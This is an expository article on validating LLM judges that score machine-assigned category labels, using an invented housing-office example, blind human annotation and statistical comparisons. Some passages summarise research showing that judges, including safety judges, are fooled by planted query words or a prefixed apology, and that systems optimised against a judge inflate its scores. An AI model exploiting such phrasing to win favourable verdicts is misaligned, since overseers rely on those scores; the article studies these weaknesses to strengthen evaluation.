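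GPT-4o largely resisted the nonsense passages. Real but irrelevant passages with planted query words fooled all the models more, though GPT-4 usually gave them only the lowest passing grade. Models and prompts that agreed more with human assessors, as measured by kappa, tended to be harder to fool (the correlation between kappa and average error was −0.68), but the simplest prompt had a respectable kappa and still did badly on this test. Alaofi and colleagues point out that people are also prone to matching words. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact error rates are weak evidence about current models.

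Phrasing can have a similar effect on judges of safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of responses to risky requests and left the rest unchanged. Safe refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge may treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. The researchers asked 11 judges to compare each response with the version that began with an apology, where the correct verdict was a tie. They also had judges compare responses from different models, with an apology added to one of the two.

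| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic twin | Shift in win rate between different models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 points | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The second column is closer to normal use. Its effects are much smaller because the responses also differ in substance, but a 15-point shift is still enough to reverse many comparisons. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily more resistant to such phrases.

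The phrase "habitability problems" in a summary of the tenant's letter might act like a planted query word, and so might a rationale that opens with "This is a repairs and habitability issue". Either could make a judge more likely to accept the label, even if the judge and labeller come from different companies. This is an inference from the search and safety experiments, neither of which used category labels. A team could test it by rewriting summaries to keep every fact but avoid the category names, or by adding the name of a rival category. If the verdicts change, the wording affected them.

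### Stable totals and unstable labels

If labelling models make different mistakes, replacing one with another should change the results. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to sort texts by 16 language models, including GPT-OSS-120B itself, into subjects such as mathematics and literature. As a check, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Opus relabel 32,768 of the texts.

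The five most common categories stayed largely the same. All three labellers also put more than half of the GPT-OSS models' texts under mathematics or programming, so that finding doesn't depend on GPT-OSS labelling its own work. But any two labellers agreed on only 72% to 75% of individual texts, and all three agreed on 63%. (The labellers could invent category names, and Kwon and Zou merged variants such as "sport" and "sports".)

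The total for a category can hold steady because other texts replace those that leave it. That is somewhat reassuring for someone who only wants to know the most common subjects, but not for an office that uses the labels to send letters to different teams, since a new labeller might redirect a quarter of them.

The figures also imply that at least two of the three labellers agreed on about 92% of the texts. A majority vote would therefore give most texts a label, though not necessarily the correct one. Kwon and Zou looked over about 200 of the GPT-OSS labels and found them reliable enough, but they didn't measure accuracy against human labels. The shares could also be stable because all three models made the same mistakes.

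### Judges inside the pipeline

A team that has a judge will naturally want to use it to improve the labels as well as score them. Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, argues in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* (2026) that this gradually makes the scores meaningless. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people about current search systems. Developers then build the judge's signal into new systems, for instance to rank results or filter training data. The judge then rewards systems for matching its own judgments, and nobody notices because the scores look good. As an extreme case, Dietz imagines defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, an old keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score, whatever its quality.

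The same thing can happen with labels. In the earlier housing example, 80 of 100 labels were right, and the judge rejected 4 right labels and 6 wrong ones. Suppose the office has the labeller pick a different category after every rejection. The 4 right labels become wrong. If the new category is right for 3 of the other 6 letters, 79 labels are now right, one fewer than before. But if the judge accepts right and wrong labels at the same rates as before, it would accept about 8 of the 10 new labels, which raises the total accepted from 90 to about 98.

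A better judge would have improved the labels, and Dietz accepts that judges often improve systems, even by human standards, but objects to using the same judge to measure the improvement. Dietz argues that hidden labels, varied prompts and panels of judges don't solve this for long, because developers can build anything in the evaluator into the system too. Human judgment is the exception because nobody can build it into a system as a reusable component.

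A fixed set of human verdicts can also stop being an independent check, because developers can train a model on it. Dietz asks for fresh verdicts on the current system's output, which avoid this problem. People also need to reach those verdicts before seeing the machine's answer, because those who see it first often just approve it, as Dietz warns in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*.

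One reply is that a judge can still be useful where someone has verified it. Dietz agrees, provided that people repeat the check in every round of evaluation. The reply seems right for an office with a fixed codebook, a stable pipeline and a judge used only for scoring. The office could check the judge on a sample of letters and rely on it for similar ones, but would have to check again after changing the labelling model or adding a retry step.

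How much human labelling a judge saves depends on its accuracy. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the trusted labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one. This limit applies when a model judges its own labels under the same conditions.

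### Changing the judge's model family

Using a judge from another family removes some of the overlap in mistakes. On the leaderboard with 349 models, Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures, give the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both are wrong. Sharing a company adds 6.6 percentage points to that rate, and sharing an architecture adds 7.6. In the second row of the first table, where both models get 120 letters wrong, the judge would accept about 65 wrong labels from a labeller that shares its company and architecture, and 48 from one that shares neither. The reduction could be larger, since unrelated models may also both be wrong on fewer letters.

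Most of the overlap would remain, however, and more accurate models don't necessarily have less of it. On the other leaderboard, when both models were wrong, two from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2.2 points more often, while two that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so 13.5 points more often. Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent either. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Liu, Li and colleagues describe one source of hidden links in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. A judge trained on another model's evaluations can learn to prefer that model's responses.

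More recent work has found the same overlap among judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a stronger one among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of labels, a correlation of 0.21 means that both are wrong on about 7.4%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between ordinary language models and decision models. Possible causes include overly literal reading, shared training and conventions missing from the grading instructions, but the data couldn't separate them. If the missing conventions are the cause, a clearer codebook would help more than another judge.

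A panel of judges from several model families can still be useful. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges matched human raters better than one large judge did. But three judges that accept Repairs aren't three independent votes. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the judges' shared errors were ignored.

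## Why human annotation serves as the reference, and when it fails

Because LLM judges can share mistakes, most teams have people check the judges' verdicts. But people misread letters too, so the housing office needs a reason to trust their verdicts over the judge's. The usual argument for trusting people has three premises: people define the categories for their own use, annotators can read the full text, and annotators' mistakes are unlikely to have the same causes as the pipeline's.

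### The case for human verdicts

The tenant's letter belongs under Eviction only because the housing office decided to file such letters there, presumably so that someone acts before 31 March. Another office could reasonably file it under Repairs. An LLM judge that chooses Repairs here is wrong, even if its reading is sensible, because the categories exist to serve this office's staff.

LLMs don't always adopt the definitions in their prompts. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five datasets of toxic, hateful or offensive messages, each with its own definition. Models did better when their explanation of the concept was close to the dataset's definition. When a model got a message wrong, an improved prompt fixed the error only 34.8% of the time.

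Human annotators also help expose bad definitions. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, point out that human annotators ask questions about a vague category, while an LLM can return plausible labels without flagging the problem.

But this premise gives authority to the office and its codebook, not to every annotator the office hires. An annotator who has never seen the borderline rule has no better claim to be right than the judge.

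Annotators can read all 2,400 words of the letter, but one with two hundred letters to label might stop after the first page. That page is all about repairs, so the annotator would make the same mistake as a labeller with a 500-word limit. Asking annotators to copy out the sentence they based the category on makes skimming harder.

For finding pipeline artefacts, the most important premise is the one about the causes of mistakes. Let H be 1 if the human accepts a label and 0 if the human rejects it. As before, J is the judge's verdict and F is whether the label really fits. The team has to use H in place of F, so it measures:

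J − H = (J − F) − (H − F)

The judge's apparent error is its real error minus the human's. If people overrate both pipelines by the same amount, their errors cancel when the team compares the pipelines. In this invented example, the figures are in percentage points:

| | Summary-mediated labels | Direct labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's real overrating | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| Judge compared with blind annotators, who overrate both pipelines by 6 | 11 | −1 | 12 |
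| Judge compared with annotators who saw the labels and overrate the pipelines by 14 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The blind annotators make many mistakes, but the comparison with them still shows the full 12-point difference. The comparison with the other annotators shows only two points. A team might trust this second comparison more because the judge seems to agree well with people.

Blind annotators' errors won't cancel perfectly when two pipelines are compared. Suppose an annotator accepts 95% of fitting labels and rejects 90% of unfitting ones, at the same rates for every pipeline. The annotator will underrate a pipeline with 84% accuracy by 2.6 points and one with 70% accuracy by 0.5, so the measured gap between them will be about 2 points too small. That error is tolerable if the team is looking for a 12-point difference.

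Blind annotation hides the machine's label, its source and the judge's verdict from the annotators. People also respond to source tags, as the experiment with health answers showed. Annotators can't accept or reject a label they haven't seen, so they choose a category from the codebook instead. The team counts the machine's label as accepted if it matches the annotator's choice.

### Annotators who see the machine's answer

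In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to label Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, such as "joyful" and "ironic", and asked two people to check the results. For the first 40 texts, the annotators saw the model's labels and corrected those they disagreed with. Their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. The researchers then hid the model's labels. They report "a slight decrease" in agreement, without giving a figure, and say the work took about 50% longer. They went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts the annotators checked.

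That saved time, but a small difference in agreement can mean a large difference in the number of errors people find. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of labels. Perfect annotators who don't see its labels will agree with it on 90%. If they see its labels first and accept half of its errors, they will agree on 95%, and the estimated error rate will fall from 10% to 5%.

The published scores are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. On a measure that ignores labels both raters left out, the annotators' agreement was 0.791 with each other, and 0.818 and 0.803 with the model. Two people who correct the same draft separately will tend to match the draft better than they match each other. But the model's labels came from a majority vote over three runs, and if that vote fell between the two annotators' own judgments, annotators who never saw the model's labels could produce the same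 pattern.

*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbot conversations, separates the two kinds of check. Annotators first labelled the items using only the guidelines. Where they disagreed with the LLM judge, they then saw its label and rationale and decided whether the label was acceptable. They accepted many of these labels, but the researchers warn against reading this as independent agreement.

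Blinding can also fail by accident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku decide which reported incidents matched a question about AI chatbots. Four people rated a shuffled sample, supposedly without seeing the model's answers. One of them agreed perfectly with the model on which incidents were full matches (a kappa of 1.0), which no other pair of raters did. The researchers flag this result as possible leakage and don't rely on it.

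The model's average kappa with people on that question was 0.81, compared with 0.68 between people. If the 0.81 includes the pair that agreed perfectly, the other three pairs averaged about 0.75, and the model's lead shrinks by about half. The perfect score might be luck in a small sample, or the rater might have seen the model's answers in a shared file or asked a chatbot for help.

Blind annotation can reveal a consistent fault in a judge. In *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), two graduate students graded the relevance of 300 pairs of queries and software "skills" for AI agents, without seeing each other's grades, any model output or the answer key. They gave the same grade to 97.7% of the pairs. Their consensus grade differed from the main LLM judge's on 108 pairs and was higher on 100 of them, so by their standard the judge was too strict. Annotators who had seen the judge's grades first might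 have accepted many of them.

### When people are the worse standard

Sometimes the judge is more accurate than the annotators. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with human annotators on 522 support cases at Airbnb. Both checked whether a machine-written summary covered the customer's issue, captured what the support agent had promised and was true to the conversation. An expert auditor supplied the correct answers.

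Accuracy was nearly the same. The judge scored 97.4% on the customer's issue and the annotators 95.9%, and the other gaps were smaller still. But most cases had the same correct answer, so the useful comparison is on the rare ones, presumably the faulty summaries. These approximate counts follow from the published rates:

| Question | Rare cases | Judge: found / false alarms | Annotators: found / false alarms |
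|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue | 27 | 16 / 1 | 17 / 9 |
| Agent's promises | 12 | 7 / 11 | 4 / 8 |
| Truthfulness | 22 | 16 / 23 | 10 / 20 |

The judge did better than the annotators overall, although its lead on promises comes from three cases and the annotators found one more problem with the customer's issue. Neither the judge nor the annotators would make a good reference. The comparison also depends on the auditor's answers being correct, so it supports more careful human annotation rather than doing without it.

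Published human labels can be wrong too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two datasets in which experts had marked whether summaries contained claims that the source article didn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same summaries, and two people reviewed cases where the models and the dataset didn't all agree. When both models contradicted the dataset, the reviewers' final labels matched the models' in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the other. On the first dataset, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.66% to 96.17% when measured against the revised labels.

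The procedure favoured that result. The reviewers saw the models' reasons and the exact words the models objected to, and they applied their own definitions of an unsupported claim. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided, and two of the five votes came from the models. The reviewers did not check cases in which both models agreed with the dataset, so three-way agreement could only rise, and any mistake that all three shared stayed in the data. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the study does not give a reliable estimate of how many.

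Blind comparisons give stronger evidence. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used survey answers about immigration that crowdworkers had compared by how much fear each answer expressed. Qwen 2.5 72B scored the same answers. The researchers picked 60 pairs that the crowdworkers and the model had ranked in opposite orders, and four new annotators judged which text expressed more fear without knowing either ranking. A majority chose the same text in 42 pairs, and in 41 of those it was the text the model had ranked higher.

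*Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports a similar result for essays. Three assessors who didn't know where the scores came from preferred the model's empathy score to the crowdworkers' in 18 of 20 cases.

Both studies chose cases of extreme disagreement. A human score that is far off by chance is especially likely to end up in such a sample, so the model's success there doesn't mean it beats people on ordinary cases. The annotators in the immigration study also agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.413). Two of them were co-authors, as were all three assessors in the empathy study. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat old crowdworkers' labels as the truth, because the evidence against those labels came from other people, who were reading blind.

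### Low agreement on evaluative language

Some categories are so difficult that people disagree even after training. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks, with two students per talk. They first decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation. Agreement (kappa) was above 0.5 for talks on education, entertainment, politics and technology, but much lower for history and psychology. They then labelled each evaluative sentence as Affect (feelings), Judgement (of people's behaviour) or Appreciation (of things). Agreement on these categories (alpha) ranged from −0.04, no better than chance, to 0.54.

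Fatigue and imperfect English probably explain some of this, since none of the students were native speakers. The guidelines also left important questions open. Students had to label a sentence by its overall meaning, but the guidelines didn't specify whether that was what the speaker stated or what the speaker implied. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose Appreciation and the other chose Judgement. In a long sentence with two evaluations, two students each labelled a different one. The housing codebook would cause the same problem for the tenant's letter if it didn't have its borderline rule.

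Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong, because people can share a misunderstanding just as models can. On entertainment talks, the students agreed fairly well with each other, but agreement was among the lowest of any subject once the researchers added a senior linguist's labels.

Low agreement between people can also make a judge look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies on a quality called "Endorse", and their agreement with each other had a kappa of only 0.40. Two LLM judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average rating. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the judges outperformed the experts, because averaging smooths out each expert's quirks. The same caution applies to GPT-4's high agreement with the human majority in TnT-LLM.

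### Items with more than one right answer

People can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study ratings for which more than one answer is reasonable (indeterminate ratings). Most tests of judges require each rater to pick one answer (forced choice). Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable (response sets).

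They separate three reasons why human ratings vary. Raters interpret an item differently, their attention lapses, or they find two answers reasonable and have to pick one. With slightly different letters from theirs, the model is:

O = S(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who would endorse each set of answers after careful thought. The matrix E describes how lapses change the sets they report, and S describes how they pick one answer from a set. The result, O, is the distribution of forced choices, which is all most teams collect. Very different views can produce the same O. If half the raters accept a label, the raters may be split between firm supporters and firm opponents, or they may all think either verdict is fine and choose at random.

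A difference in how the judge and the annotators treat unclear labels can look like a pipeline artefact. Suppose that of 100 labels from one pipeline, 70 clearly fit, 10 clearly don't and 20 could go either way, such as Health hazards for a letter about mould in a bedroom. The judge and the annotators agree on which labels belong in each group, but when forced to accept or reject the 20 unclear ones, the annotators accept 5 and the judge accepts 18. Overall, the annotators accept 75% of the labels and the judge accepts 88%, so the judge appears lenient by 13 points. If another pipeline produces no unclear labels, the gap appears only for the first pipeline.

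The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. A team can avoid this problem with little effort by adding a "both are reasonable" option or letting blind annotators list every category they would accept.

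Annotators may use such an option to avoid hard decisions, so they should use it only where the codebook leaves the answer open. It would not apply to the tenant's letter, because the housing office wrote its borderline rule to settle cases like that.

### Categories without a clear definition

Halterman and Keith take the opposite approach to disagreement by considering only tasks where a complete codebook gives each document one right label. Any error then comes either from a gap in the definitions or from someone misapplying them.

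Halterman and Keith's main example is the category "protest". Of four codebooks they compare, one requires at least three participants and another sets no minimum. One excludes protests in which the protesters use violence, while others include riots. Their earlier *Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes a dataset on political violence in Pakistan that excludes all non-violent protests. Whether a peaceful or violent march is labeled a protest therefore depends on the codebook, and none of the definitions is more accurate than the others.

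Halterman and Keith also simulated what happens when a researcher wants to estimate the effect of peaceful protests but the codebook doesn't mention violence. In the simulation, peaceful protests slightly raise an outcome, such as the vote against the government, and violent ones sharply lower it. With a complete codebook, 1,000 expert labels are enough to correct the errors in 10,000 LLM labels, and the estimate is right on average. With the incomplete codebook, the estimate is wrong however accurate the LLM is, because the experts' labels don't separate peaceful protests from violent ones either. This result follows from how the simulation was set up, so it isn't evidence of how often real codebooks fail this badly. Still, a judge that agrees perfectly with experts may be repeating a fault in their labels.

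Two missing rules can cause most of the disagreement between a judge and a person. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an LLM judge and a human annotator checked 521 fields from machine-written references and disagreed on 102. Two consistent differences explain 66 of these disagreements. In 29 cases, one link led to a preprint and the other to the published paper. The person treated these as versions of the same work, while the judge treated them as a more serious mismatch.

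Human annotators and LLM judges sometimes work from different instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers use SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of summaries and one of the two datasets that Atasoy and colleagues re-examined. The original annotators had a definition of fluency and rated five summaries together on a scale from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that tested LLM judges on these ratings, one used its own definition and another gave none. The papers also used different scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. Low agreement in such a test might reflect the difference in instructions more than the quality of the judge.

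A difference in definitions isn't in itself a pipeline artefact. Suppose the judge sorts letters by what most of the text is about, while the office sorts them by what the tenant wants. The judge will then accept Repairs for the tenant's letter whether the label came from a summary or from the full text. This leniency can still distort a comparison if one pipeline wrongly assigns Repairs more often. The team can compare verdicts within each category. If the judge is equally lenient about Repairs labels from both pipelines, the team should first clarify the definition in the judge's prompt. That may not be enough, because better prompts fixed few errors for Casanova and colleagues.

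### Minimum conditions for a usable reference

Annotators need the full text, including any attachments that count as part of it, and the same codebook as the judge. *Tiny Moves* (2026) gave human raters the exact prompt it gave the LLM judge. Before the main round, two experts should independently label a small sample using only the codebook. Halterman and Keith suggest they should reach near-perfect agreement. If they don't, the codebook probably needs another rule.

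The annotators should then work without seeing the machine's labels. This takes longer, but a small blind sample is better for finding artefacts than a large one from people who saw the labels. A larger sample reduces random error, but not annotators' tendency to defer to the machine.

At least two people should label every text, because one person's labels don't show how often another careful reader would disagree. The rule for combining their labels also affects how strict the reference is. *Tiny Moves* counts an error only if both raters flag it. If each rater independently catches 80% of errors, both will catch only 64%, so the reference is lenient and an accurate judge looks too strict. Counting an error when either rater flags it would catch 96%, but would also include both raters' false alarms.

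It is better to have a third person adjudicate after reading the letter, the codebook and both annotators' reasons, still without seeing the machine's label. The adjudicator should also review some of the letters the annotators agreed on, in case both made the same mistake. If two categories remain defensible, the adjudicator should record both, and the team should report those letters separately, because a judge would not be wrong to accept or reject either label.

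## Comparing judge and human verdicts on the same items

The housing office can use its blind human verdicts to check whether its judge favours one pipeline. The judge and the annotators each compare the two pipelines on the same letters. If the judge gives one pipeline a larger lead than the annotators do, or puts it ahead when they put it behind, part of its score comes from the judge favouring it.

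### Collecting the verdicts

The office draws letters at random and runs each one through both pipelines, giving each letter a direct label and a summary-mediated one. It removes source tags, rationales and summaries before judging. The judge gets the whole letter, the codebook and one label at a time, and accepts or rejects the label. If both pipelines assigned the same category, one verdict counts for both.

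Because the annotators work blind, one reading of each letter yields a human verdict on both labels, and a strict annotator is equally strict with both pipelines. If one person checked all the direct labels and another all the summary-mediated ones, a difference between the two people would look like a difference between the pipelines.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to the statistics package evalstats, recommends choosing the items for human labelling completely at random within each condition and tuning the judge on other data. If the office adjusted the prompt until the judge did well on these 200 letters, the judge would probably do worse on the rest.

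A judge that is normally given summaries or rationales should do the task twice, first without them and then with them. The change in its verdicts shows how much including them adds to the effect of the error mix.

Many careful validations don't make this comparison. For *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of how markets react when governments put pressure on the US central bank, three people checked a language model's classifications of 250 events without seeing its output. The researchers validated only the final label, reasoning that this captures errors from every earlier step. That is a sensible way to measure how good one pipeline's labels are, but it can't reveal favouritism because there is no second pipeline to compare.

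### Two hundred letters with two labels each

Here are invented results for 200 letters:

| | Direct labels | Summary-mediated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human accept | 136 | 134 |
| Only the judge accepts | 8 | 34 |
| Only the human accepts | 12 | 6 |
| Judge and human reject | 44 | 26 |

The judge accepts 168 summary-mediated labels (84%) and 144 direct ones (72%), so it puts the summary pipeline 12 points ahead. People accept 140 (70%) and 148 (74%), which puts the summary pipeline 4 points behind. The difference in gaps is the judge's gap minus the human gap:

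D = (J_S − J_D) − (H_S − H_D) = 12 − (−4) = 16 points

J and H are the acceptance rates of the judge and the humans, and the subscripts S and D stand for summary-mediated and direct. Rearranging the terms gives (J_S − H_S) − (J_D − H_D). The judge's acceptance rate is 14 points higher than the humans' for the summary pipeline and 2 points lower for the direct one, so the difference is again 16 points.

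The usual measures of agreement look fine until the office separates the pipelines:

| | Direct | Summary-mediated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| Specificity | 85% | 43% | 63% |

The judge ranks the pipelines in the reverse of the human order. If a report gave only the pooled agreement of 85% and kappa of 0.60, the judge would seem decent, and readers would have little reason to doubt its ranking.

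Separate kappas are better, but they don't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. If the 34 and the 6 in the first table changed places, the judge would be too strict with summary-mediated labels, yet their kappa would still be 0.45. Specificity shows that the judge was too lenient with them. It accepted 34 of the 60 summary-mediated labels that people rejected, compared with 8 of the 52 direct labels that people rejected. Many of the 34 could be cases like the tenant's letter, where the label Repairs fits most of the text. A difference this large also rules out using one shared correction for both pipelines. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that shared calibration can reverse a comparison and give the reversed result high apparent confidence.

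### Resampling whole letters

A different 200 letters would have given a somewhat different result, so the office needs an interval around the 16 points, which it can get from a bootstrap. A computer draws 200 letters from the original 200 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates D. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

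The bootstrap has to resample whole letters, each with both labels and all its verdicts. The 400 pairs of verdicts aren't independent, because a confusing last paragraph can mislead the judge about both labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples of items that its judges had scored under two conditions. In that paper, clarifying the grading instructions without human labels made the judges agree more with one another but not with people, which is a reason not to skip the human verdicts.

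The counts in the first table don't fully determine the interval, which also depends on how often the judge makes mistakes about both labels of the same letter. If those mistakes are unrelated, the 95% intervals are roughly these:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's gap (summary minus direct) | +12 points | +4 to +20 |
| Human gap | −4 points | −13 to +5 |
| Difference in gaps | 16 points | 9 to 23 |

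The office can be confident that the judge favours the summary pipeline, but direct labels may not be better, because the difference between the two pipelines in human verdicts might be zero. If the office had used only the judge, it would have reported a statistically significant win for summaries.

Letters on which the pipelines agree add nothing to D. If both pipelines chose the same category for 130 of the 200 letters, they receive identical verdicts on those letters, so the whole difference comes from the other 70, where it is 46 points. When two pipelines rarely disagree, the difference in gaps can therefore be small even if the judge strongly favours one of them on the letters where they disagree.

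### Wrong verdicts and correct rankings

A judge can be wrong about many individual labels and still rank pipelines correctly. For example, a judge might accept 99% of fitting labels and 39% of unfitting ones, whichever pipeline they come from. It would then accept 75%, 84% and 93% of the labels from pipelines that are 60%, 75% and 90% accurate. The ranking is correct, but the gap between the best and worst pipelines shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18.

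Something like this may explain why GPT-4o ranked search systems much as human assessors did in experiments by Mohtadi and colleagues, even though its kappa with the assessors was only about 0.5 to 0.6.

A judge can rank pipelines in a different order from humans when its error rates differ between them. The judge's gap is the human gap plus D, which was 16 points against direct labels in the 200-letter example. A 4-point human lead for direct labels would therefore become a 12-point deficit, while a 20-point lead would shrink to 4. This makes correctly ranking a very good classifier above a very bad one weak evidence that a judge can rank two similar ones.

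### Models with several properties

Summary-mediated labels may also differ from direct ones in other ways, such as naming broader categories or coming with words that also appear in the category's definition. A statistical model can estimate how the judge responds to several such properties at once.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that every item has a hidden score, Zʰ, for how good people consider it. The judge's own score depends on Zʰ and on properties that make its verdicts differ from people's:

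Zˡ = βZʰ + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Each X codes one property, such as whether a label is summary-mediated (1) or direct (0). β measures how closely the judge follows the human score. Each γ measures how much a property shifts the judge's score when the human score stays the same, so a positive γ for summary-mediated labels means the judge is too lenient with them.

Nobody can observe Zʰ, so the office fits a logistic regression that predicts the human verdicts from the judge's scores and the properties. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the judge's score is its log-odds of acceptance, which the office can calculate from the judge's output probabilities or estimate by running the judge many times. Suppose β is 1, γ for summary-mediated labels is 1, and people are evenly split on direct labels that the judge scores at zero. If the judge has an 80% chance of accepting each of two labels, one direct and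 one summary-mediated, the regression predicts that people would accept the direct one 80% of the time and the summary-mediated one about 60% of the time.

Maia Polo and colleagues derive standard errors for the γs, so a team can test whether each one differs from zero. In tests with six judges and two collections of chatbot responses, verdicts adjusted by their model matched human ratings better than the raw verdicts did, but neither collection involved category labels. The method also assumes that one hidden score explains both judge and human verdicts, whereas the difference in gaps doesn't require such a model.

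*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' choices between pairs of AI-written code with the choices 13 LLM judges made on the same pairs. A language model scored which response in each pair was better on properties such as clarity and error handling. The researchers then used these properties to fit one regression to the developers' choices and a separate one to each judge's choices. If a property has a larger coefficient for a judge than for the developers, the judge gives it too much weight.

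Judges' and people's preferences differed significantly on eight properties. In chat-based coding, for instance, judges preferred longer explanations of the code and people preferred shorter ones. The housing office could compare the judge's and the annotators' coefficients in the same way for properties of its labels, such as the pipeline and the breadth of the category.

Comparing coefficients in this way has some problems. For individual judges, Mittal and colleagues count a gap when the judge's 95% interval excludes the human coefficient, which ignores the uncertainty in the human coefficient. Resampling the items, refitting both regressions each time and calculating an interval for the difference would be safer. Random inconsistency also shrinks logistic coefficients towards zero, so a consistent judge may seem to give every property more weight than inconsistent people do. Finally,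 a language model scored the properties, and its criteria for clear code may match the judges'.

### Properties that also affect fit

A property can influence the judge's verdicts without being a bias, because it may also affect whether a label fits. Suppose people accept 90% of labels that name specific categories and 40% of those that name broad ones, because broad categories fit less often. If the judge accepts 90% and 60%, it is too lenient with broad labels by 20 points.

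The judge's verdicts alone show a 30-point penalty for broad labels. Removing that penalty would raise the judge's acceptance rate for these labels to 90%, widening its gap above the human rate from 20 points to 50. Maia Polo and colleagues warn in general terms that removing the influence of a feature that both people and judges value can widen the gap between them. The adjustment has to remove only the part of the feature's influence that people don't share.

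The office could also make a subtler mistake with the same numbers. Suppose half of the summary-mediated labels are broad, compared with a tenth of the direct ones:

| | Judge accepts | People accept |
|---|---|---|
| Summary-mediated | 75% | 65% |
| Direct | 87% | 85% |

Compared with the human verdicts, the judge's verdicts favour the summary pipeline by 8 points. But the judge treats a broad label the same way whichever pipeline it came from, so the pipeline effect disappears in a statistical model that includes label breadth. Someone might then report that the judge has no pipeline artefact.

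That would be wrong for anyone comparing the pipelines, because the judge still overrates the summary pipeline by 8 points. The model with breadth shows where the 8 points come from, which is useful for fixing the judge's prompt. The office should therefore report the unadjusted difference in gaps and use the model with breadth only to look for causes.

### The alternative annotator test

Teams often ask a more general question, which is whether a model can take the place of a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, answer it with a procedure that needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items. Applied to verdicts on labels, it works like this:

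1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as the person left out.
2. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's. This is the judge's advantage probability. Calculate the person's advantage probability in the same way. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's probability is higher than the person's minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
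4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The test has an advantage over a fixed threshold for kappa because it compares the judge with what people achieve on the same task. On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, at least one of six models passed with at least one of the prompts they tried.

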